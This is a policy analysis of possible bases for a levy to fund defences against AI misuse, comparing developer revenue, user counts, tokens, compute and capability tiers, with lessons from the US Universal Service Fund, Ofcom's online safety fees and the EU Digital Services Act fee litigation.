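Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, and its operating loss exceeded $8 billion, according to a confidential filing that Reuters saw, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The company then published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. It shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic later reported about $17 billion for the third quarter.

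OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. The $10 billion in revenue reported for the third quarter of 2026 comes from a single unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

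A levy should use the revenue a company records over a full year under a named accounting standard, rather than annualised revenue, which is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. In September 2026 the press put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. The Financial Times then reported, from documents given to the company's backers, that it was close to $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to allow comparison with Anthropic (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026)). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead reports that investors took $40 billion and added 70% growth themselves. At the 2.5% rate the Australian Academy of Science suggested, the $20 billion gap would change the levy by $500 million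 a year.

### What revenue gets right and wrong

Revenue has a considerable advantage as a base because developers usually want it to look large. A company that shows investors high sales would struggle to justify a much lower figure to a levy authority. Revenue also rises with commercial use, so it should at least roughly track costs that grow with a model's reach, such as fraud investigations. More efficient training doesn't reduce revenue, and a model keeps adding to the base for as long as customers pay for it.

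But revenue measures how much customers value a model, which may have little to do with how much it costs others. In the invented example from earlier, the hacking model had 20,000 users and cost about $100 million to defend against, while the chatbot had 200 million users and cost $210 million. If the hacking model sells for $1,000 a year and the chatbot earns an average of $50 per user, their revenues are $20 million and $10 billion. Splitting the $310 million in proportion to revenue would charge the chatbot's developer about $309.4 million and the hacking model's developer about $0.6 million.

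Price cuts weaken the link further. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If customers did the same work for 40% less, the levy on that work would fall by 40%, but banks would have just as many fraudulent payments to investigate.

A profit base spares developers that are losing money, even if they lose it by spending heavily on training and research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of its computing spending went on training, research and internal use. A profit levy would let a developer deduct the cost of training the model that others must defend against. Its receipts would also be erratic. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic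 grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and a headline carried by 24/7 Wall St. (2026) put the third quarter at a loss of $567 million. A 2.5% revenue levy would have collected about $290 million in the second quarter and $425 million in the third.

However, a charge on revenue does not depend on a company's costs, so a young company with heavy costs may find $425 million hard to pay. Revenue is a better guide to ability to pay among established companies than among start-ups.

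### A revenue base that shrank

The US Universal Service Fund, the fund in the *Consumers' Research* case, shows how far the rate of a charge on revenue can rise over 25 years. The FCC sets the rate each quarter by dividing the fund's projected costs by phone companies' projected interstate and international revenue from end users, a method set out in its *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026). In 2001 the revenue base was $79.9 billion and the rate was 6.9%, according to Mattey (2021), in *USForward Report*. By the last quarter of 2026 the rate had reached 42.0%, according to USAC (2026), the non-profit company that runs the fund.

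The following figures come from the FCC's *Universal Service Monitoring Report* (2025). Each year's rate is the average of its four quarterly rates, and the last column is the same companies' non-telecoms revenue, which includes broadband.

| Year | Base | Average rate | Non-telecoms revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $57.5bn | 17.9% | $311bn |
| 2018 | $50.9bn | 19.0% | $337bn |
| 2020 | $41.4bn | 23.6% | $380bn |
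| 2022 | $34.9bn | 27.7% | $443bn |
| 2024 | $32.9bn | 34.4% | $469bn |

Higher spending doesn't explain the rise in the rate. Phone companies reported collecting $9.1 billion in universal service surcharges in 2016 and $8.9 billion in 2024, so their customers paid about the same amount at nearly twice the rate. Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that the third-quarter rate for 2026 set a record even though the FCC had reduced projected demand by $125 million.

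The base was $7.22 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). It fell to $6.91 billion in the fourth quarter, according to USAC's *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026), and the rate rose from 38.8% to 42.0%. If the base had held steady, a rate of about 39.5% would have raised the same amount.

Much of the shrinkage comes from a legal definition. US law separates telecommunications services, which carry a customer's messages unchanged, from information services, which process or store information. The FCC classed cable broadband as an information service in 2002, broadband over phone lines in 2005 and text messages in 2018. It briefly reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, but chose not to apply the charge to it. As people replaced long-distance calls with email and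 messaging apps, they kept paying the phone companies, but for services outside the base.

Mobile plans made this worse, because one monthly price covers calls, which count towards the base, and data, which doesn't. Mobile revenue counted as telecommunications fell from $75.3 billion in 2015 to $27.5 billion in 2024, though Americans kept using their phones. Cheaper calls account for some of the fall, but the companies also decide how much of each bill to count as calls.

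The fund now spends more on broadband than on voice, yet its charging method has changed little since the 1990s, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025). Reformers have proposed several other bases:

- **Broadband revenue.** Adding $100 billion of it to the 2024 base would have cut that year's rate from 34% to about 7%. It would also have put a charge on internet bills, including those of some households the fund is meant to help.
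- **Phone numbers or connections.** A flat monthly charge on each would be harder to avoid by relabelling revenue, but would weigh most on people who use their phones little.
- **Large online platforms.** Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, argued in 2021 that technology companies should contribute because they profit from the networks. This would probably need a new law.
- **General taxation.** Congress could pay for the fund directly, which would remove the problem of the base but expose the fund to yearly budget disputes.

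The comparison with AI has limits, since AI revenue is growing fast and a levy on it would not run short soon. But if companies later sell AI as an ordinary part of office software, phones and search engines, a base restricted to "AI products" could shrink while use of the models rises. A levy on group revenue would avoid this problem, though it would still charge conglomerates for everything else they sell.

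### Ofcom's compromise

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, funds its enforcement of the Online Safety Act 2023 by charging companies on a base narrower than group revenue but wider than product revenue. Under its *Guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue* (2025), the base is worldwide revenue from the parts of a company's regulated services where users may come across other users' content, search results or pornography. The threshold for paying is £250 million a year, which the technology secretary accepted in Kendall (2025), *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom had considered anything from £200 million to £500 million suitable, according to CMS's *Online Safety Act*.

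The fee is a cost-sharing levy, so every payer owes the same percentage of its qualifying revenue. In 2025 Ofcom expected the percentage to be between 0.02% and 0.03%, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). A company with £10 billion in qualifying revenue would therefore owe £2 million to £3 million. More than 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first year, and the invoices went out in October 2026, according to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025).

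A company is exempt if its revenue from UK users is below £10 million. This protects foreign firms with few British customers, but it makes the fee jump at the threshold. A company with £300 million in qualifying revenue worldwide owes nothing if £9.9 million of it comes from the UK, but owes a fee on the whole £300 million if its UK revenue rises to £10.1 million. That fee is £90,000 at a rate of 0.03%, but would be £7.5 million at 2.5%, about three-quarters of the company's UK revenue.

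Worldwide revenue suits a defensive burden in one respect, because an attacker in one country can use a model to break into a hospital in another. Ofcom chose it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th September 2025* (2025), because it reflects the global nature of online services and treats providers fairly. But if many countries used this method, they would all be charging the same revenue. If 50 countries each charged 0.03%, a developer would owe 1.5% of its worldwide revenue in total, and at 2.5% each it would owe 125%. Countries that wanted to raise substantial sums this way would have to agree on how to divide the base.

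Mixed businesses must attribute revenue on a "just and reasonable basis". They have to submit their calculations, explain why they chose the method and have a senior manager vouch for the evidence. Ofcom also suggests asking whether the company would have earned the money without the regulated part of its service. An authority could ask the same about AI. If a search engine earns $100 billion from advertising and would have earned $90 billion without its AI answers, the test attributes $10 billion to AI. But nobody can observe the $90 billion, and the company has an interest in a high estimate. In the first year of Ofcom's scheme, some providers left out recommended evidence and received formal demands for more.

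Ofcom's timetable would work poorly for AI developers. Ofcom bases its fee for 2026/27 on revenue in 2024, when Anthropic earned about $0.4 billion. Anthropic earned over $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a levy with the same delay would charge it on revenue equal to little more than 1% of its current sales.

The Universal Service Fund avoids the delay by charging on forecasts and correcting them later. If a company forecast too much revenue, USAC refunds the charge on the excess at the average of the year's two lowest quarterly rates. If it forecast too little, USAC charges the shortfall at the average of the two highest. At 2025 rates, a company would get back 36.15% of any excess but pay 37.35% of any shortfall, before smaller adjustments. Deliberately forecasting low would therefore delay part of the payment but increase the total.

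### Bundles, resellers and transfer prices

Bundling is the easiest way to reduce reported AI revenue without losing a customer. Suppose a company sells office software for $24 a month and an AI assistant for $16, or both for $30. It could declare that the software accounts for $24 of the bundle and the assistant for only $6. The usual rule against this divides the bundle's price in proportion to what each product sells for alone, which gives the assistant 16/40 of $30, or $12. This rule fails when the company stops selling the assistant separately. The authority could then set a fixed share for such bundles, as the FCC has long done for mobile phone plans.

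A fixed share creates a loophole if companies can choose when to use it. Suppose the fixed share is 30%, and a group has two subsidiaries whose true shares are 20% and 40%. The group would report actual revenue for the first and use the fixed share for the second. The FCC closed this loophole for filings from February 2003 by requiring mobile companies to make a single choice for all affiliates in the same category.

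The revenue a developer reports from sales through cloud resellers depends on how it records the resellers' fees. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters estimated that the fees came to about 16 cents per dollar of these sales in 2025, as published in Business Standard. Anthropic records the fees as an expense, so a $100 sale adds $100 to its revenue. A developer that recorded only what it received would report about $84 for the same sale.

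Ofcom follows whichever treatment a company uses in its ordinary accounts. For an AI levy, it would be fairer to count the price the final customer pays. To avoid counting a sale twice or missing it, the Universal Service Fund has companies leave out sales to resellers that contribute to the fund, but they must include sales to resellers that don't. Under the same rule, either Amazon or Anthropic would pay the levy on each sale of a Claude model through Amazon's cloud.

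Transfer prices, which companies in the same group charge each other, matter most for a profit base. Suppose a developer's British subsidiary sells $100 million of AI services and pays a sister company abroad $95 million for the right to use the model. Its British profit is at most $5 million, but its British revenue is $100 million. Tax authorities test such prices against what unrelated companies would have paid, which is hard to establish for a model that nobody else owns. The rule for a revenue levy is simpler. It ignores sales within the group, counts all sales to outsiders and assigns them to the customer's country, whichever subsidiary sends the bill.

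### Locating customers, and the trade response

Digital services taxes already assign revenue to the places where users are. Since 2020, the UK has charged 2% on the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from users who can reasonably be assumed to live there. France charges 3%. To calculate French advertising revenue, it multiplies a company's worldwide advertising revenue by the share of its users who are in France. It locates users mainly by IP address. A company with $10 billion in worldwide advertising revenue and 4% of its users in France would owe 3% of $400 million, or $12 million.

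This should work for chatbot subscriptions but less well for sales to businesses. If a software firm in Dublin buys access to a model and builds it into a product for hospitals in Manchester, the developer sees only an Irish customer. The authority could require large business customers to declare where their own users are, or accept the billing address and tolerate some error. National revenue is also a small base outside the US, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025.

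The larger obstacle has been American retaliation. The taxes have high revenue thresholds, so they fall mainly on American companies. In 2020, after an investigation under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which permits tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices, the US announced 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods. It suspended them before they took effect, and did the same in 2021 with tariffs on goods from the UK and five other countries. France and the UK kept their taxes.

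The pressure returned in 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada that June over its 3% tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. India abolished its levy on online advertising the same year. In December the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies, including Mistral, with fees and restrictions if the EU did not change its treatment of American technology firms.

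The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, but the United States can still impose tariffs under Section 301, a separate law. A country that charged American developers a percentage of revenue would risk duties on its exports even if it spent the money on its hospitals. It could reduce that risk by charging its own developers on the same terms and keeping the total close to a published defence budget, but Washington might still see the levy as another digital tax.

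## Do user numbers measure the exposure a model creates?

Unlike a levy on revenue, a levy on user numbers would count people who use a model for free. The main argument for it is that every extra user is another chance of misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a scammer, and each scammer costs banks $10,000 a year in investigations. A chatbot with 200 million users then has 20,000 scammers, who cost banks $200 million a year, or $1 per user.

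A model with more users also has more people relying on it. If someone tampers with a chatbot so that it recommends a fake banking website, the number of customers the banks have to warn depends on how many people follow its advice.

### Who is missing from the count?

Both arguments concern reach-driven costs, but a user count is a very poor guide to capability-driven costs. If the developers of the hacking model and the chatbot in the earlier example split their combined $310 million burden in proportion to users, the hacking model's developer would pay about $31,000 towards the $100 million its model costs others.

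A single skilled user can also do a lot of damage with a popular model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding tool in a data theft and extortion campaign that targeted at least 17 organisations. That criminal adds as much to a user count as a student who wants help with an essay.

Business customers cause the opposite problem, because one account can serve millions of people. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a developer's model may appear in the developer's records as one customer. OpenAI's models reach more than two million companies, according to Business Novinite's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*. An authority could make those companies report their own users, but it would then count the same person separately at a bank, an airline and a phone company.

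Software agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, need no human user once they are running. One customer can run a thousand of them overnight. Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model, because people who run it on their own machines don't report to the developer.

### Does misuse rise in proportion to users?

Developers' misuse reports don't show whether user numbers measure exposure, because they mostly describe selected cases rather than the rate of abuse. The cases do suggest that serious attackers don't simply choose the most widely used model. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A group like that would presumably choose the most capable model it could get, however many other people used it.

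Figures for more common kinds of abuse are hard to interpret because the number of detected cases depends heavily on what a product can do and how hard the company looks for them. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. ChatGPT's user numbers grew roughly fourfold over a similar period. OpenAI had also added ways to upload images and expanded its capacity to review reports, so the roughly 20-fold rise in reports per user does not show that the average user had become 20 times as likely to offend.

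A better test would apply one detection method to random samples of conversations over several years. Even then, an auditor would have to decide how to treat people who come back after a ban. A scammer with 50 accounts may look like 50 users, which would make the rate of abuse per user seem lower than it is.

### How the EU divides a bill by users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services and recovers the cost through an annual fee. This is a cost-sharing levy for oversight, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains how to calculate it. The Commission estimates its costs for the following year and gives each service a basic fee:

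basic fee = total cost × (U × T for the service) ÷ (sum of U × T for all services)

T is the fraction of the year for which the service was subject to the extra duties. U is 1 for a service with 45 to 54.9 million users and rises by 0.2 for every further 10 million, so a service with 60 million users has a U of 1.2.

A cap also limits a company's fees for all its services to 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. The other companies pay whatever the cap prevents the Commission from collecting, again in proportion to U × T. If that takes one of them above its cap, the Commission passes on the excess in the same way until it has allocated the whole bill.

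Suppose three invented companies must pay €20 million between them, and each has had one service under supervision for the whole year.

| | Video platform | Chatbot | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU users | 250m | 185.6m | 60m |
| U | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Basic fee | €10m | €7.6m | €2.4m |
| Group profit | €30bn | Loss | €12bn |
| Cap | €15m | €0 | €6m |
| After sharing out the chatbot's fee | €16.1m | €0 | €3.9m |
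| Final fee | €15m | €0 | €5m |

The marketplace pays more than twice its basic fee because the chatbot lost money and the video platform reached its cap. The chatbot has three times as many users as the marketplace and pays nothing. Very large companies can also owe nothing after a loss. Amazon made a net loss of $2.7 billion in 2022, which would have reduced the cap on its 2023 fee to zero.

For a company at its cap, the fee in effect depends on profit, not users. Meta was probably at its cap for 2024, when it put its fee at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The Commission set the fee for 2024 supervision in late 2023, and the cap was 0.05% of Meta's 2022 profit of $23.2 billion, which is $11.6 million, or about €11 million.

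The sums are small for companies of this size. The Commission charged €54.8 million in total in 2025 to pay for supervision in 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which doesn't list what each company paid. It had collected about €58 million the year before (also reported by Euronews, 2025), but it hired staff later than planned and spent only €42.6 million. It will subtract the €15.7 million surplus from its estimate for 2027, so a company that joins the scheme in the meantime will benefit from money that others overpaid.

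The same cap would make it almost impossible to pay for defence. The payers would need combined annual profits of at least £830 billion to raise the £415 million the UK has set aside for defence and testing.

### Why the court annulled two of the fees

Companies report their own user numbers to show whether they have reached the DSA's threshold, but the Commission did not use those numbers to set the 2023 fees. The companies had counted users in different ways, and some would not disclose their methods. The Commission instead used data from two market-research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It attached a description of that method to each company's fee decision.

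In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures. The EU General Court rejected this argument. It found good reason for a common method, since the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, not on its exact number of users. But it ruled that the method belonged in a delegated act, because the user count is essential to the fee. The Commission must consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the member states can object to it. The Commission had instead put the method in an attachment to a fee decision, which avoids that scrutiny.

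On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the fees for TikTok and for Meta's Facebook and Instagram (CJEU, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The judges feared that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to pay for supervision, so they kept the fee decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final.

The court did not rule on TikTok's complaints about the cap, the redistribution of unpaid fees or the way the method treated different platforms. Tar and Newman (2025) concluded in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the fairness of using outside data remained open. The judges accepted such data in principle but did not decide whether these particular estimates were fair.

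*Meta and TikTok Challenge EU Supervisory Fee Under Digital Services Act*, a summary on the news site Particle.news, reports that TikTok also complained that the Commission had counted people twice if they used more than one device. Under a cost-sharing levy, double counting changes the shares only if it inflates some companies' counts more than others. Inflating every count by half would leave the shares unchanged, but if the method counted each TikTok user 1.5 times and each user of other services 1.2 times, it would overstate TikTok's size relative to the others by 25%.

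The Commission appealed against the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that it also appealed against the TikTok judgment. Both appeals were still pending at the end of March 2026. Until they end, the judgments are not final and the 12 months do not begin. The Commission has still set the 2025 fees, and every company paid on time. In July 2026, the EU's legal database showed no amendment to the 2023 regulation.

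Meta, TikTok and Google had brought five cases by March 2025, according to Euronews. A year later the European Commission listed eleven, including new ones from Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. A legislature charging AI developers by number of users could avoid at least the procedural part of these disputes by putting the counting method in the law itself.

### ChatGPT's users in Europe

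OpenAI publishes a European user count under the DSA, but only for ChatGPT's search feature.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2m |
| March 2025 | 41.3m |
| September 2025 | 120.4m |
| March 2026 | 159.1m |
| September 2026 | 185.6m |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the March 2026 figure from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The September 2025 figure, which OpenAI published that October, was already far above the threshold of 45 million. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* still called designation hypothetical, because it was unclear whether a chatbot fell into any of the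 Act's categories. The following April, a Commission spokesman said that the Act could cover language models but that this needed case-by-case analysis (Williams and Meijer, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*).

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply by January 2027. OpenAI had first reported a user figure above the threshold more than ten months earlier. A user count is therefore of little help until officials decide what kind of service they are counting.

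The fee will take longer still. For fee purposes, designation begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, so OpenAI should owe little or nothing for ChatGPT for 2026. The Commission would set the first full fee for ChatGPT in late 2027, based on OpenAI's 2026 profit. If OpenAI reports a loss for that year, it will owe nothing, and the other companies will pay ChatGPT's share.

In August 2026 OpenAI claimed a much larger global figure of 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Most of the gap comes from users outside the EU. The EU has about 450 million people, so at least 750 million of those users must live elsewhere.

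The two figures also measure different things. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call the search users "only a slice" of its EU user base. According to Business Novinite, the global figure also includes OpenAI's other products, such as the programming tool Codex. The EU figure is a six-month average, which understates the current number of users when use is growing quickly. The timescale partly offsets these differences, because OpenAI has usually given its global figure as weekly users. A monthly count would be higher, since it includes people who visit only once or twice a month.

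OpenAI warns against using its EU figure for other purposes, and it would be a poor base for a levy to fund defence. The figure counts people who use ChatGPT's web search, but someone who asks ChatGPT to write a scam email does not need web search. A levy on search users would also give OpenAI a reason to make the model search the web less often, which would shrink the count without reducing the number of scams.

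According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, recital 77 of the Act and a 2023 Commission document give guidance on who counts as an active user. Under the recital, someone who uses a service once in the period counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Companies may also leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. Leaving out bots is sensible for a social network, but a similar rule in an AI levy could exclude the agents that do the most work.

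### Charging for use instead of users

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. A count of users misses this growth, so an authority might prefer to measure what people do with a model. Here are three invented groups of customers over one month:

| | Active users | Paid seats | Tokens | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
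| 1,000 students on a free plan | 1,000 | 0 | 50 million | 0 |
| A bank whose assistant serves 1 million people | 1 | 0 | 5 billion | 0 |
| One attacker running 50 agents for 100 hours each | 1 | 1 | 5 billion | 5,000 |

A levy on users would charge the students 1,000 times as much as the attacker. A levy on tokens would charge the attacker 100 times as much as all the students together, but the same as the bank. A levy on paid seats would fall only on the attacker here, but would charge it no more than any ordinary subscriber. A levy on agent-hours, the total time that agents spend running, would also fall only on the attacker and would reflect how much work the agents did. But it would treat a security firm that ran 50 agents to find and fix flaws the same way.

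Tokens, the base in the US bill introduced in September 2026, are easy to count because developers already charge many business customers by the token. But companies divide text into tokens in different ways. If a developer redesigned its tokens to hold 20% more text each, it would use, and owe, about 17% less for the same work.

A charge on tokens would also discourage some safety checks. Suppose an answer takes 2,000 tokens. To make misuse harder, the developer has the model use another 500 tokens to check whether the request is harmful, and a second model then processes all 2,500, bringing the total to 5,000. At $1 per million tokens and 100 billion requests a year, these checks would raise the annual levy from $200 million to $500 million.

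Exempting safety checks would encourage developers to relabel other reasoning as checks, as with safety research, because a model's reasoning about whether to help is often mixed with its reasoning about how to help. Lawmakers could instead charge only for the text that customers send and receive. This would exempt the checks, but also the long hidden reasoning that makes a model better at hard tasks, including attacks.

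Defenders might also pay more than attackers. An attacker can stop after finding one usable flaw, but a defender wants to find them all and then must write and test fixes. A large enough charge on tokens would make audits like the one that found the PHP flaws more expensive. Attackers could avoid the charge by running an open-weight model themselves.

The main difference between a charge on inference compute and one on tokens is that larger models would owe more per token. Inference takes roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time would owe 100 times as much per token as one that uses 5 billion. A compute charge may track capability a little better than a token charge, but a distilled model that could do the same damage with fewer parameters would owe less. The charge would also still apply to compute used for safety checks.

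Paid seats, which are subscriptions for named users, are the easiest of these measures to audit because each appears on an invoice. But they leave out everyone on a free plan and most use through other companies' software. Colleagues can also share a login, and a business can replace 100 seats with one account that its own software uses on behalf of all its staff.

Under a levy on agent-hours, if faster chips let an agent finish a task in 30 minutes instead of an hour, the levy on that task would halve even though the agent had done the same work. The authority would also have to define what counts as one agent, since one program can divide its work among dozens of others and combine the results.

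For open-weight models, downloads are the only one of these measures an authority could see from outside, but they are hardly related to use. A company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a testing system that downloads the same file every night would add 365 to the count each year.

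## Can contributions be set by what a model is able to do?

A levy could also charge developers directly for what their models can do, instead of using computing, sales or users as a stand-in. An authority would test each model, assign it to a capability tier and charge its developer the rate for that tier.

### Building the tiers

Such a levy could work in five steps:

1. The authority chooses the abilities that are costly to defend against, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software or helping a novice make a known pathogen.
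2. It designs tests of each ability and decides which results put a model in which tier.
3. It tests each model before release and assigns it a tier for each ability.
4. It charges the developer according to the tier. Suppose the cyber charge is $40 million a year in the lower tier, $200 million in the higher tier and nothing below them.
5. It repeats the tests whenever the developer upgrades the model or connects it to more powerful tools. If a model moved up halfway through the year, its developer would owe half of each charge, or $120 million.

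The law would also have to say whether the charge applies to each model or each developer. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, as having the same level of chemical and biological capability as Claude Opus 5. If a developer had three models in the lower cyber tier, a charge on each model would total $120 million, even though hospitals and banks mostly need to prepare for the strongest one. It would be fairer to charge each developer once per ability, at the highest tier any of its models has reached.

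### The levels that exist today

OpenAI and Anthropic already classify their models by dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards each one needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

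OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first time it had given a model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser during expert-led tests and built an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The definitions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 resemble OpenAI's biological levels but don't match them exactly.

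| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | CB-1: gives people with basic technical training significant help to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Higher level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | CB-2: replaces the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon |

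OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could make a known, regulated pathogen without human help, but the same model might fall short of CB-2 because the weapon would not be new. The mismatch is greater in cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest cyber models, but its summary of their test results gives no level comparable to High or Critical. A levy based on the companies' own labels could charge OpenAI $200 million for Astra but have no label on which to charge Anthropic.

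Each company decides its own levels. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders make the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic ran most of its tests of the September models in-house. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

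The UK's AISI is independent of the developers, but it publishes test results rather than tiers. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons, which are estimates of the longest task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. An authority could set tier boundaries on this scale, for example at one hour and eight hours.

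### Closer to the cause

Of the bases considered so far, capability is the most closely tied to the cause of capability-driven costs. The hypothetical hacking model described earlier cost others $100 million to defend against, but its developer would have paid less than $1 million under a split by users or revenue. A tier charge of $40 million or $200 million would also differ from the actual cost, but only by a factor of about two.

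A levy based on capability tiers would also exempt narrow, harmless models, such as a weather model that took as much computing to train as a chatbot. Capability tends to rise with training compute, but a tier levy would cover models that are unusually capable for their compute, such as a distilled model that matches the one it was trained to imitate. Better training methods would not reduce the bill, because a model that costs less to train but can do the same damage would be in the same tier.

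Capability levels can miss costs that come from how widely a model is used. OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company removed persuasion from it in 2025. A chatbot could write scam emails for millions of people without reaching any of the framework's capability levels.

Tiers also don't reflect how much a model adds to what is already available. OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021, so the twentieth model to pass that threshold counts as much as the first. A cost-sharing levy reduces this problem by using tiers only to divide a fixed budget. Suppose three developers must raise $280 million between them, and a developer in the higher tier pays five times as much as one in the lower tier. If only one developer is in the higher tier,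 it pays $200 million and the others pay $40 million each. If a second moves up, the two in the higher tier pay about $127 million each and the third pays about $25 million.

### How reliably can tests place a model?

Tests stop distinguishing between models once the best ones pass almost everything. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 newer flaws, because it was concerned that Astra might have seen the old ones in training. AISI's suite of cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The longest takes 12 hours, so an authority could not use the suite to enforce a tier that began at 20-hour tasks.

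The same thing has happened in biology. On one virology test, Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the human experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The decision then depends more on human judgement. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a catastrophic attack, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* had already called the finding that Mythos 5 fell below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the finding for Mythos 5.1 depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. Judgements like these may be good enough for choosing safeguards, but they would be hard to defend in court as the basis for an extra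 $160 million in levies.

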